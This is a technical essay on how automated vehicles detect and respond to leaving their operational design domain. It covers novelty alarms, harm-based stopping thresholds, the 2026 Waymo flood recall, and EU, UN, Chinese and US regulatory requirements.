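Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, start instead from a domain that people specify. They require a novelty detector to accept only inputs from inside it:

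{x : n(x) ≤ τ} ⊆ {x : x comes from conditions inside the ODD},

where τ is the threshold. If this holds, every exit raises an alarm. It fails as soon as the training data make an excluded condition familiar. It also fails for conditions that barely affect the image. Cheng and colleagues give the example of an ODD restricted to Munich, since a detector is unlikely to tell Munich from other German cities. A map handles that condition much better.

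Physical limits stay the same when engineers retrain the network, instruments can check them, and the stopping-distance argument depends on them. But they are coarse. Abrecht and colleagues note that nobody can specify an ODD down to the pixel, and the three detectors that Li and colleagues tested had very different limits in the same weather. A detector's limits also vary from scene to scene. Even with a clear image of a new scene and results from similar ones, Li and colleagues' method misjudged 22 percent of the weather settings, and 18 percent after four tests in the new scene.

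In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) avoid having to choose by defining separate domains, all in physical terms, for the whole system, the learned component and the network inside it. In their example, a component for takeoff must work from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There are too few data from below sea level, so the network's domain starts at sea level and something else must cover the lower altitudes.

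This arrangement is also better for a car. The example car could keep its limit of 150 m while its camera network has a stricter one at night, provided that other sensors or a lower speed compensate. The data then determine the network's limits, but those limits remain measurable.

It can make sense to train a network on data from outside the vehicle's ODD. A car that encounters rain its ODD excludes still has to complete its minimal risk maneuver in that rain. Removing all rainy images from the training data, as Dario and colleagues did with images outside their landing ODD, could therefore make the maneuver more dangerous. The developer can train the driving perception on rainy images but leave them out of the set that the novelty detector compares new images against. The detector would then test for departures from the ODD rather than for data new to the network.

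### When a novelty alarm is evidence of an exit

A novelty alarm is evidence of an ODD exit to the extent that it is more likely to sound outside the ODD than inside. Suppose the example car is outside its ODD 1 percent of the time, and its training data contain almost no fog with visibility below 150 m. If the alarm sounds 90 percent of the time outside the ODD and 5 percent of the time inside, an alarm multiplies the odds of being outside by 18 and raises the probability from 1 to about 15 percent. That justifies checking further, but not concluding that the car has left its ODD.

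Suppose engineers retrain the network on thousands of images of dense fog and update the novelty detector to match. The alarm might then sound only 6 percent of the time when the car is outside the ODD. An alarm would multiply the odds that the car is outside by just 1.2, leaving the probability at about 1.2 percent. The network may have improved, but the novelty detector has become nearly useless as an ODD monitor, and the absence of an alarm is almost no evidence that the car is inside. The developer therefore has to measure both alarm rates again after every retraining.

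How much of the image looks unfamiliar also helps identify the cause. An unfamiliar patch the size of a person is more likely to be a costume than a change in the weather. If the whole image looks unfamiliar, the cause is more likely to be fog, rain, a dirty lens or a new district with unusual buildings. The monitor can distinguish these causes using the visibility estimate, rain sensor, soiling tests and map. If the visibility estimate is also close to 150 m, the alarm adds to the evidence of a domain exit, but it adds less if the alarm and the estimate use the same camera.

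If every measured attribute is well within its limits, the car is still inside its written ODD, but the specification may omit a relevant condition. Kaakai and colleagues describe data that satisfy every stated limit but would fall outside the ODD if it included one more parameter. They warn that a system may be unable to detect such data while it operates, so the developer also has to look for them in recorded drives. For instance, if alarms keep occurring on roads covered with wet leaves and the car brakes poorly there, the developer should add leaf cover to the ODD.

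## What the vehicle should do when membership is uncertain

In the earlier calculation, the example car had a 32 percent chance of being outside its domain after a single alarm from the ODD monitor. How the car should respond depends on that probability, how much harm each possible mistake would do, and any legal duty to stop.

### A threshold for stopping

Suppose first that the car can only stop or drive on. Let p be the probability that it is outside its ODD, C the expected harm of an unneeded stop, and L the expected harm of driving on outside the domain. Both C and L include injuries, damage and delay, for other road users as well as passengers. If a needed stop does as much harm as an unneeded one, stopping costs C either way. Driving on costs L if the car is outside and nothing extra if it is inside, or pL on average. Stopping is better when

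pL > C, or p > C/L.

With L = 100C, the threshold is 1 percent, so an alarm that leaves p at 32 percent justifies stopping, even though about two in three such stops are unnecessary. In the earlier example, 95 of the 293 alarms were correct. Stopping for every alarm does 293C of harm, while ignoring them all does 9,500C (95 × 100C).

Nobody knows L/C precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough. At p = 32 percent, stopping is right whenever L is more than about three times C. The estimate matters much more when p is near 1 percent, because a developer who puts L at 10C would have the vehicle drive on, and one who puts it at 1,000C would have it stop.

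Ríos Insua and colleagues state such values in their simulation. The automated car loses 100 points for a collision and 10 for a skid. It earns 0.3 points for each cell of road it covers at top speed and 0.2 at the next speed down. A puddle taken at top speed causes a skid 95 percent of the time, so slowing for one cell is worthwhile once the chance of a puddle there exceeds 0.1/9.5, or about 1 percent. Other developers can see these values and may dispute them. A developer who gives only an alarm threshold also implies a value for L/C but doesn't state it.

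### Treating uncertainty as an exit

Under a stricter rule, which doesn't need the harm estimates, the car must act as if it were outside its ODD unless the monitor can show that it is inside.

There is a good case for this rule. A car that cannot tell whether it is inside its domain cannot rely on the developer's safety evidence, and the fog or dirt causing the uncertainty often impairs the perception it needs for driving too. The rule also does not depend on p, which few developers can check against the true conditions on the road. Finally, it gives developers a reason to improve their monitors, whereas if missing data counted as a pass, removing a sensor could increase the time a car spends driving itself.

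Taken literally, though, the rule would keep every car parked, because p is never exactly zero. A workable version again needs a threshold for how much evidence is enough, such as p below 0.1 percent. The rule is still distinctive because it requires the developer to produce the evidence.

A more serious problem is that stopping can be dangerous. Suppose the example car stops in a motorway lane in fog. A driver approaches at 25 m/s, recognizes the car from 60 m away, reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s². The driver needs 82 m to stop and so hits the car at about 18 m/s (63 km/h). If the car were still moving at 10 m/s, the gap would shrink by only 39 m before the driver matched its speed.

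The threshold therefore has to include the harm S of stopping when the car really is outside its ODD. Stopping is better when (1 − p)C + pS < pL, which gives

p > C / (C + L − S), provided that L is greater than S.

With L = 100C and S = 50C, the threshold is about 2 percent. With S = 98C, the threshold is 33 percent, so the single alarm no longer justifies stopping in that place. If S is larger than L, the car should keep moving, at least until it finds somewhere better to stop.

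Frequent stops also strand passengers. On November 18, 2026, as heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco, a Waymo passenger reported spending an hour and a half on a trip across the city. The car had pulled over about ten times at flooded streets, and the passenger could no longer reach support (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*).

Stopping can also obstruct other road users. Barmann describes another Waymo that stopped that morning in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street, blocking one of the few passable lanes. The person who filmed it said the blocked lane was the shallowest of the flooded lanes.

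Many cars may stop at once because they share software and weather. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for shared software faults (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reports that a system malfunction in April froze more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis in traffic in Wuhan, China. Its *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* reports that a power outage in December 2025 left Waymo cars stalled across San Francisco and blocking intersections. The Next Web attributes neither stoppage to an ODD monitor, but a monitor that raised the same false alarm in every car would have much the same effect.

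Defenders of the strict rule can reply that most of this harm comes from where and how the cars stop. A car that detects trouble early can leave the lane, clear an intersection or reach a side street before it stops. An operator can keep part of its fleet in the depot before a storm. Frequent unneeded stops are also a sign that the monitor is not good enough for the service, and raising the threshold would hide that problem while leaving passengers at greater risk.

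These replies work only if the car has an option between normal driving and an immediate stop. The strict rule is a sound way to decide when normal driving must end, but a poor one if it also requires the car to stop wherever it is.

### Responses short of stopping

Adding a third option changes the thresholds. The table gives invented harms in units of C, and a stop again does the same harm whether or not it is needed.

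| Response | Harm if inside the ODD | Harm if outside |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 100 |
| Slow down | 0.1 | 10 |
| Stop | 1 | 1 |

The car should choose the response with the lowest average harm. It should slow down once p exceeds about 0.1 percent and stop only once p exceeds about 9 percent. At p = 1 percent, where the two-option rule favored neither option, the car should slow down.

Lower speed shortens the stopping distance and gives the car more readings per meter of road. It also reduces the force of any crash, though on a fast road a car moving slower than the traffic around it risks being hit from behind.

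A larger following gap helps when grip is uncertain. Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 m/s, and the car ahead has better tires and can brake at 7 m/s². With a one-second delay before it brakes, the automated car needs a gap of 41 m if it can brake at 4 m/s², but 91 m if it can brake at only 2 m/s².

The car can also avoid the maneuvers that demand the most from its sensors. To make a 6-second turn across oncoming traffic, it must recognize a vehicle approaching at 20 m/s from at least 120 m away. If fog or dirt has reduced the distance at which it can recognize vehicles to 100 m, the car can still drive straight on at a suitable speed, but it should not make the turn.

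*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) distinguishes three policies after a fault, each of which needs different working hardware: normal driving, degraded driving, and a minimal risk maneuver only. The paper also checks sensing separately by direction, since a car can have enough sensing overall but too little on one side. For example, a car with a blocked right-hand camera may be able to stay in its lane but not to pull over safely to the right. The case study uses invented parameters, so it cannot show how much hardware a real car needs for each policy.

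Rerouting works when the problem is local and the car has evidence that another road is better. The car can detour around a flooded underpass, but a detour doesn't help if fog covers the whole region.

Asking a person for help takes time and depends on someone being free. Suppose 500 cars each make one request every ten hours, and each request occupies a remote operator for three minutes. On average, 2.5 operators are busy. If a storm makes every car pull over and request help ten times in an hour and a half, about 167 operators are needed. A company that staffs for an ordinary day will therefore have too few, so the car needs a safe response that it can carry out while it waits.

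The minimal risk maneuver is the last resort, but it can also fail. The planned stopping place may be flooded or unreachable, so the car has to check it and keep an alternative. Ferreira and Fallahi cite evidence that both the timing of the maneuver and the way the vehicle stops affect safety.

### When slowing down restores membership

Slowing down in fog makes the example car safer, but it never brings the car back inside its ODD. The ODD as written requires at least 150 m of visibility at any speed.

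The developer could write limits that depend on speed instead. At 20 m/s the car stops in 70 m, which is about 47 percent of the minimum visibility. Suppose the ODD keeps that proportion and requires

v·t + v²/(2b) ≤ 0.467·V,

where t is the one-second delay, b the available braking and V the visibility. Each combination of visibility and braking then has its own highest permitted speed.

| Visibility | Available braking | Highest permitted speed |
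|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 4 m/s² | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
| 100 m | 4 m/s² | 15.7 m/s (57 km/h) |
| 75 m | 4 m/s² | 13.2 m/s (48 km/h) |
| 40 m | 4 m/s² | 8.9 m/s (32 km/h) |
| 150 m | 1 m/s² | 10.9 m/s (39 km/h) |
| 75 m | 1 m/s² | 7.4 m/s (27 km/h) |

A speed-dependent limit also reduces the effect of uncertainty. If the car estimates visibility at 155 m with a standard deviation of 15 m, the 95 percent lower bound is about 130 m. That is below the fixed limit, so the car cannot establish with 95 percent confidence that it is inside its ODD. With a speed-dependent limit, it can do so by slowing from 20 to 18.4 m/s.

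The developer has to validate these limits with tests at each speed. A car that recognizes pedestrians well at 150 m of visibility may do disproportionately badly at 40 m, because lidar echoes fade faster there than the formula assumes. Driving below a certain speed is also unreasonable on a motorway, so the rows at the bottom of the table may apply only to city streets.

Leaving the domain is sometimes unsafe at any speed. Deep water can stall or carry away even a slow car. A closed lane or a road missing from the map is outside the domain however slowly the car drives. On a 10 percent downhill slope with a peak friction coefficient of 0.1, gravity pulls the car downhill about as hard as the tires can brake, so the car cannot stop. In these cases, slowing is useful only as preparation for stopping or turning away before the boundary.

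### Restricted operational domains

A car's limits can also change because part of the car has stopped working. Colwell, Phan and colleagues (2018), in *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction*, propose shrinking the ODD while the vehicle drives, to match what it can still do. They call the result a restricted operational domain (ROD). As Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, describe the design, a supervision layer runs alongside the driving software in four steps:

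1. System health monitors check the state of the driving system.
2. The ROD manager uses their results to determine which restrictions apply.
3. The ROD monitor checks whether the vehicle is operating within them.
4. The system supervisor selects an operating mode, such as an emergency maneuver.

Suppose dirt blocks the example car's right-hand camera and shortens the range of the front one. In the notation used earlier, the manager might replace the specification with

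Spec_R = Spec ∧ (v ≤ 13 m/s) ∧ ¬(lane change to the right).

At 20 m/s the car is now outside its restricted domain, although the road and weather have not changed. The supervisor slows it to 13 m/s, which brings it back inside the domain, and the trip can continue. If the manager had instead excluded night driving and it was dark, changing speed would not help, and the supervisor would have to choose a minimal risk maneuver.

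Colwell implemented the approach as a proof of concept in the University of Waterloo thesis *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*. Unlike a single fallback, the approach lets the vehicle adapt its response to whatever still works, so it can continue a trip after a rear camera fails, though a front camera failure would end the trip.

Nolte and colleagues point out that Colwell and colleagues left the connection to the driving algorithms for future work. Without it, the planner might keep choosing lane changes that the supervisor then has to block. Nolte and colleagues want the planner to take the restrictions into account. They also want a separate, faster fallback for critical errors, because a planner's tactical decisions can take seconds, and a vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels 40 m in two seconds.

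The idea was designed for system failures, but a developer could extend it to missing evidence. If low sun prevents the car from measuring visibility, the manager could permit only stretches of road where a recent roadside reading showed good visibility. This relies on a health monitor detecting the glare. If it doesn't, the manager won't restrict anything, and the common-cause problem recurs.

An operator can restrict a whole fleet in the same way. When Waymo paused freeway driving in four cities in May 2026, its cars there kept operating on ordinary streets, as Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports.

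### Gathering evidence while slowing down

The car can wait for more readings before it commits to a response. With the filter described earlier, which combines one reading per second, p is 0.5 percent after one alarm, 19 percent after two in a row and 92 percent after three. If the car has to make a final choice, then under the invented harms above it should slow down after the first alarm and stop after the second.

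Waiting one more second is better. Suppose the car drives slowly while it waits. Driving slowly outside the ODD does 10C of harm over an average excursion of 100 seconds, so one second adds about 0.1C if the car is outside, or 0.02C on average. The chance of a third alarm is about 20 percent, and the car then stops, at a cost of C. Otherwise p falls to about 1.2 percent and the car continues slowly, with an expected harm of about 0.22C. The total is

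0.02C + 0.2 × C + 0.8 × 0.22C ≈ 0.4C,

compared with C for stopping at once.

The extra second also prevents many unnecessary stops. If false alarms occur independently in 2 percent of readings, two in a row occur about every 42 minutes, but three in a row occur only about every 35 hours. A run of false alarms caused by a low sun would still stop the car unnecessarily.

Waiting for more readings means the car travels farther before it stops, which matters most before an abrupt boundary such as ice or deep water. If the car holds 20 m/s during three seconds of readings, it needs 130 m to stop. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² during those seconds in response to the first alarm, again after a one-second delay, it needs 96 m. A developer can therefore gain time for a better decision by making the first response mild and reversible.

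Planners formalize such choices as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the vehicle never observes the true state directly and acts on a probability. Let H(p) be the lowest total harm the car can expect from now on. Then

H(p) = minₐ [h(p, a) + Σₒ P(o | p, a)·H(p′)],

where a is an action, h its immediate expected harm, o the next observation and p′ the updated probability. The calculation for the extra second is one step of this formula.

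The formula's advantage is that it counts the information an action produces as a benefit. Washing a camera or braking firmly on an empty road has a small immediate downside but may greatly change p. Nolte and colleagues cite a proposal for vehicles to test their remaining capabilities with occasional "self-characterization" maneuvers.

For the two-state example, the solution is a few thresholds on p. With many attributes, sensors and maneuvers, exact solutions become impractical, and an approximate policy is harder to check than a rule such as "slow down at the first alarm". The results also depend on the assumed error rates. It might be safer to use the model offline to choose a few simple thresholds, then test those.

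After an isolated alarm, one quiet reading brings p down to 0.03 percent, low enough for normal speed. With a false alarm every 50 seconds on average, a car that responded to every change in p would keep slowing down and speeding up, which would annoy passengers and confuse drivers behind. Hysteresis helps here too. For example, the car could keep its lower speed until it has had 30 seconds without an alarm, but at this false alarm rate it would then drive slowly about 45 percent of the time. A 5-second hold would reduce that to about 10 percent.

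The controller of Ríos Insua and colleagues has a stricter rule for emergency mode, its most serious response. Once the car enters this mode, it stays there until it has stopped, and it may restart only after checking the operating conditions again.

The vehicle also needs to keep a record of earlier stops. Pulling over for water three times is good evidence that the district is flooding, even if the next street looks dry. The vehicle should then consider ending the trip somewhere safe, since it could keep having to stop if it continues.

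### The Waymo flood recall

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, detected possibly impassable water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove on. The water swept the car into a creek, according to Claims Journal (2026). Nobody was hurt. Waymo issued its flood recall after the incident.

The car slowed, a graded response that could not bring it back inside its operational design domain. Slowing reduces the force of hitting the water, but not the water's depth or current. Even a small probability that the road was impassable would have justified stopping before the water's edge, provided the car could do so without a serious risk of being hit from behind. The Next Web's article on the repeated floods blames the lack of a hard-stop condition for water, but Waymo's filing with NHTSA does not confirm this, because Waymo left the field for the cause blank.

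The same day, Waymo applied its interim remedy to all the affected vehicles. The remedy excluded more places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on April 24. The filing describes no change to what a car does if it still encounters water. On May 11, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a remedy and required an amended report describing one.

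The interim remedy failed in Atlanta on May 20, when an unoccupied Waymo got stuck on a flooded street during a storm. Waymo told AJC (2026), the news site of *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, that the flooding began before a flash flood advisory went out, and that such alerts are only one of the inputs it uses.

In the same article, an AJC videographer described a trip as a passenger in which several responses failed. The videographer said the car first tried to pull over for safety but got stuck in a flooded church parking lot, and a remote agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for 5 to 10 minutes and then got out by itself. Finally, it entered deeper water under a bridge, although traffic in the lane to the left was moving more easily, and an agent reversed it again. The trip normally takes 20 minutes but took two and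 a half hours.

The car drove into the water at normal speed, which suggests that it had not recognized the water or had not recognized how deep it was. In San Antonio, by contrast, the car detected the danger and kept going, so a rule that makes cars stop for detected water would fix only that failure. The recall also concerns only faster roads, so it may not cover every place where the passenger's car got stuck.

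By May 21, Waymo had paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, where it had been offline since late April. The Next Web concludes that the software patch did not work. More precisely, the exclusions depended on foreseeing the flood, and this storm flooded the streets too quickly for that. AJC asked Waymo how a car would respond to flooding not caused by weather, such as from a burst water main, but Waymo did not answer.

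During the November storm in San Francisco, the main problem was cars that stopped. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, but cars had already blocked traffic by then. Stopping was still a reasonable choice where the depth of the water was unknown. Barmann reports that firefighters rescued two people from cars in floodwater that morning, and that water in part of the Mission District reached about three feet (0.9 m).

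A car that has stopped in front of water can gather more evidence by watching other vehicles. If several ordinary cars cross one lane without difficulty, that lane is probably shallow enough, although a truck's crossing is much weaker evidence. Such evidence might have let the Waymo on Oak Street clear the lane it was blocking, and it might have favored the left lane under the bridge in Atlanta.

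Barmann (2026) reports in *Monday Morning Headlines* that Waymo's pause ahead of the next storm began at 4 am on November 23 and had no end date. No final remedy for the flood recall appears to have become public by early December 2026.

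## What the law requires a vehicle to detect about its own limits

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a driverless vehicle in the European Union to perform a minimal risk maneuver and stop when it reaches the boundary of its ODD. The regulation governs type approval, in which a national authority checks a vehicle design before the manufacturer can sell it across the EU. It covers driverless vehicles that serve a predefined area, drive a fixed route between two hubs or park themselves.

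Section 3 of the regulation's Annex II in effect requires an ADS to have an ODD monitor. The ADS must recognize the conditions and boundaries of its ODD and determine whether it may activate. It must detect and respond when any ODD condition no longer holds, and it must be able to anticipate exits from the ODD.

### The EU list of conditions

The manufacturer sets the limits of the ODD, but the regulation lists conditions that the ADS has to recognize:

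- rain and snow
- time of day
- light intensity
- fog and mist
- road and lane markings
- road category, such as the number of lanes
- geographical area, if applicable

The words "if applicable" appear only beside the last item, which suggests that every ADS must recognize the other six, even if its ODD does not restrict them. The list contains no quantities. It includes fog, for example, but gives no visibility in meters.

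The list omits road grip and traffic density, but it is not exhaustive, and the duty to detect a lost condition applies to everything in the ODD. The example car would therefore have to monitor grip as well as visibility. A manufacturer that left grip out of its ODD would have no explicit duty to detect ice, so the regulation gives manufacturers some reason to leave out conditions that are hard to measure.

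The manufacturer must also show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk throughout its ODD, which includes icy roads if the ODD has no grip limit. This requirement should discourage manufacturers from leaving the limit out, but it helps only if the approval authority notices the omission and asks about ice.

Grip also matters for the regulation's collision rules. If another vehicle cuts in, the ADS must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is at least

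TTC = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the relative speed, β the braking, ρ the delay before braking starts and τ the time it takes to build up. For ordinary passenger vehicles, the regulation sets β at 6 m/s², ρ at 0.1 s and τ at 0.3 s. At a relative speed of 60 km/h the result is 1.64 s. The regulation adds that the ADS must meet these requirements "independently of environmental conditions".

On a road at the example car's grip limit, where it can brake at only 4 m/s², it would need 2.33 s. It would be inside its ODD but unable to meet the rule by braking. Driving more slowly would not solve this, because the time the rule allows also shrinks as the relative speed falls. Braking at 6 m/s² requires a peak friction coefficient of at least 0.61. Read literally, the rule therefore assumes good grip without requiring the ADS to check for it.

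### Stopping at the boundary

The regulation does not state how early an ADS must anticipate leaving its operational design domain. If the example car began to brake at the boundary, it would stop 50 m past it. Stopping that far outside may be acceptable in thickening fog, but not at the edge of deep water.

The duty to stop also leaves little room for the milder responses described earlier, such as slowing down. However, the regulation's definition of a control strategy includes temporary restrictions, such as a lower maximum speed, as a response to "reaching ODD boundaries". A manufacturer can reconcile these provisions by writing speed-dependent limits into the ODD, so that the car has to stop only when the ODD allows no speed in the current conditions.

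Once the vehicle has stopped, it may set off again only after its own checks or an operator has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. The example car in fog would have to measure visibility while stationary, so the methods that compare the same object from two distances would not work.

### What an EU authority checks

A manufacturer applying for approval must supply a list of every variable the ADS senses, with its working range, and state the limits of the ODD. It must also describe how the vehicle stays safe when rain, dust, water or packed ice affects the ADS. The authority assesses these documents, makes spot checks and arranges some physical tests. It must check what happens when the ADS reaches its ODD boundaries, among other situations.

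The regulation sets no detection delay or miss rate for any of this, and neither does the official guidance. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) states that an ADS must be able to monitor whether it is inside its ODD, but offers no guidance on the section about ODD boundaries. An addendum on testing, published under the same title (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), offers none either. It explains that the authority must conduct or witness some physical tests, but may decide how many and which.

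A few tests reveal little about how often a monitor misses an exit from the operational design domain. If an authority drove a car into artificial fog five times and the monitor detected every exit, the result would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only miss rates above 45 percent.

The regulation also limits false alarms, again without giving a number. The testing rules that Ciuffo and colleagues quote in the addendum require tests to confirm that the ADS does not disrupt traffic, for example by blocking the lane with too many minimal risk maneuvers. A manufacturer therefore has to keep both errors low, but without numerical limits, an authority in one country could accept a monitor that another would reject.

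The tests also concentrate on conditions inside the ODD. An authority can ask for further scenarios if they are part of the ODD, and the test site must match the ODD in characteristics such as friction. Apart from the check at the boundary, these rules don't specify how far beyond its limits a vehicle must stay safe. The regulation's definition of unreasonable risk compares the ADS with manually driven vehicles "within the operational design domain", so it leaves out the time a vehicle spends outside the ODD without detecting it.

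Records from approved vehicles could reveal missed ODD exits, but the required data are not designed for this. The ADS must log the start of each minimal risk maneuver, with the time, the position and, as appropriate, the reason. If the example car drove through fog with 120 m of visibility without detecting the exit, the log would have no entry. UN recommendations for data recorders, as summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, list ODD exits among the events to record. But a vehicle can record only the exits it detects. To find the others, an authority would have to compare continuous position data with readings from roadside weather stations.

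### The 2026 amendment

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* left the section on ODD boundaries and its list of conditions unchanged. Its main purpose was to prepare for vehicles with automated valet parking in unlimited numbers. Until then, a small-series scheme had allowed at most 1,500 registrations a year of each type of driverless vehicle.

A new annex sets extra rules for parking at up to 30 km/h, including one for false alarms. If a vehicle appears to leave its ODD, for instance because its position is briefly inaccurate, but then confirms that it is still inside, it may continue immediately. This avoids unnecessary stops in a garage with poor satellite reception. But the annex does not limit how long the vehicle may take to confirm its position, and at 30 km/h it would travel 25 m in three seconds.

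The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the parking tests. These criteria could include numerical limits on detection, but each authority would have to work out its own.

### Systems with a human driver

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways and similar roads. The system must detect every situation in which it has to return control to the driver. For an event known in advance, such as the end of a motorway, it must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does not respond. After the request, it normally waits at least 10 seconds before starting a minimal risk maneuver. At 20 m/s, a 10-second wait followed by braking at 4 m/s² covers 250 m, compared with 70 m for the driverless example car. For an unforeseen event, the system must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem, but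 the regulation sets no limit on how long detection may take.

Regulation 157 also requires that, at speeds up to 60 km/h, the system detect road users at least 46 m ahead. A testing organization checks the range the manufacturer declares. When weather shortens that range, the system must have strategies to detect this and compensate, such as slowing down or handing over to the driver. The manufacturer describes these strategies and an assessor reviews them, but the regulation does not specify how reliably the system must detect that its range has shortened.

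UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 driver assistance and requires less. Because the driver is always in control, the United Nations accepts in the introduction that such a system may be unable to recognize certain environmental conditions. The regulation distinguishes requirements that a system must always meet from weaker ones, which allow for cases it cannot handle.

A Level 2 system could therefore comply even if it entered fog without recognizing it, but a Level 3 system would not comply if it failed to notice that the fog had shortened its sensor range. The difference is reasonable if the driver notices the fog and understands that it affects the system. The crashes in the US investigation of Tesla's Level 2 system are evidence that drivers do not always do so.

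### The new UN rules

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted two texts on automated driving. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026) explains that the two have similar technical content but different legal effects. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognize one another's approvals, while Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States.

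Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of the regulation on July 30. Unless more than one fifth of them object within six months, it would be considered adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027, but it would not bind countries that had objected. Each country has to bring the global technical regulation into national law before it applies there.

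A co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that both texts depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) similarly describes the global text as a framework that does not prescribe a single performance metric. Manufacturers must validate the ADS in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

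The manufacturer therefore has to argue that the vehicle's ODD monitor will detect an exit in time, and the authority has to judge that argument. The safety case for the example car could state that its monitor misses fewer than 1 percent of exits into fog. A good assessor would ask for such a figure, though a less demanding one might accept a description of the sensors.

How much assessors ask for may depend on separate guidance on how to apply Regulation 185. A draft was due to go to WP.29 in November 2026 and could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The regulation could therefore enter into force about two months before the guidance is adopted.

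One proposed change to the draft, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, concerns operation outside the ODD. It replaces "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions", which fits cases such as sudden fog, where nobody is at fault. It also refers to "an ADS feature" instead of "the ADS". This matters because one vehicle can have several features with different ODDs, so a car that leaves the domain of its motorway feature may still be inside that of its city feature.

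GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes another proposal, from WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, that the guidance on safety cases should recognize that both ODD attributes and their values can depend on one another. A safety case for a car with a lower speed limit in rain would then have to treat rain and speed together.

A European Commission proposal reduces the detail on evidence from tests of the fallback response, meaning what happens after the ADS detects that it cannot continue. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the Commission wanted manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios and justify the total number, but removed references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. This gives manufacturers flexibility for very different vehicles, but it also makes it easier to call a handful of successful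 tests sufficient without calculating what failure rate they rule out.

### China and the United States

According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published GB 44721:2026, a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, on July 30, 2026. It will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. If a person fails to take over from a Level 3 system, the ADS must perform a minimal risk maneuver and be able to change lanes during it. This addresses the danger of stopping in a live lane, but changing lanes in fog relies heavily on sensors that the fog may have impaired.

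China's representative told the UN working group that its national rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions. The Chinese standard may therefore be an early test of whether more specific requirements are practical.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no authority examines the ODD monitor before sale the way an EU authority does. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked in January for public comments on whether the UN requirements were feasible, whether they conflicted with US standards and how they might affect innovation. The United States is a party to the 1998 agreement, so it is expected to start a process to adopt all or part of the global regulation, but it can decline if it gives written notice explaining why.

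NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters, including ones on safety cases, roadworks and remote assistance. None has ODD monitoring in its title, though a chapter on system capabilities could cover it.

For now, the main federal tool is the recall, as with Waymo's cars and flooded roads. A recall relies on a record of failures, which can prove that a vehicle failed to detect a condition. But a lack of recalls doesn't show that a monitor works, particularly in a small fleet that has driven in little bad weather.

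### Icing rules for aircraft

Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem. Certification for flight in icing conditions used to cover only clouds of small supercooled droplets. In 1994, an ATR 72 airliner flew through larger drops, which froze behind the parts of the wing that its de-icing system protected. The plane crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, killing all 68 people on board. Since 2015, a US rule, 14 CFR 25.1420, has covered these larger drops for many transport airplanes, mainly the smaller ones.

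A manufacturer may certify such an airplane for all large-drop conditions, some of them or none. Unless the airplane is certified for all of them, it must have a means of detecting that it has entered conditions outside its certification. It must then be able to operate safely while it leaves all icing conditions.

The rule sets no maximum detection time, but the manufacturer has to account for the delay. Appendix O of the same regulations describes how:

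1. Start with the ice that may already be on the airplane from conditions in which it is allowed to fly.
2. Add the ice that forms before the crew can detect the large drops.
3. Add two more minutes of ice, to allow for the crew's response and coordination with air traffic control.
4. Add the ice from the flight out, including 17.4 nautical miles (32 km) through a cloud of large drops.

The manufacturer must then show that the airplane still flies safely. The manufacturer may use a slow detector, but the airplane must fly safely with more ice.

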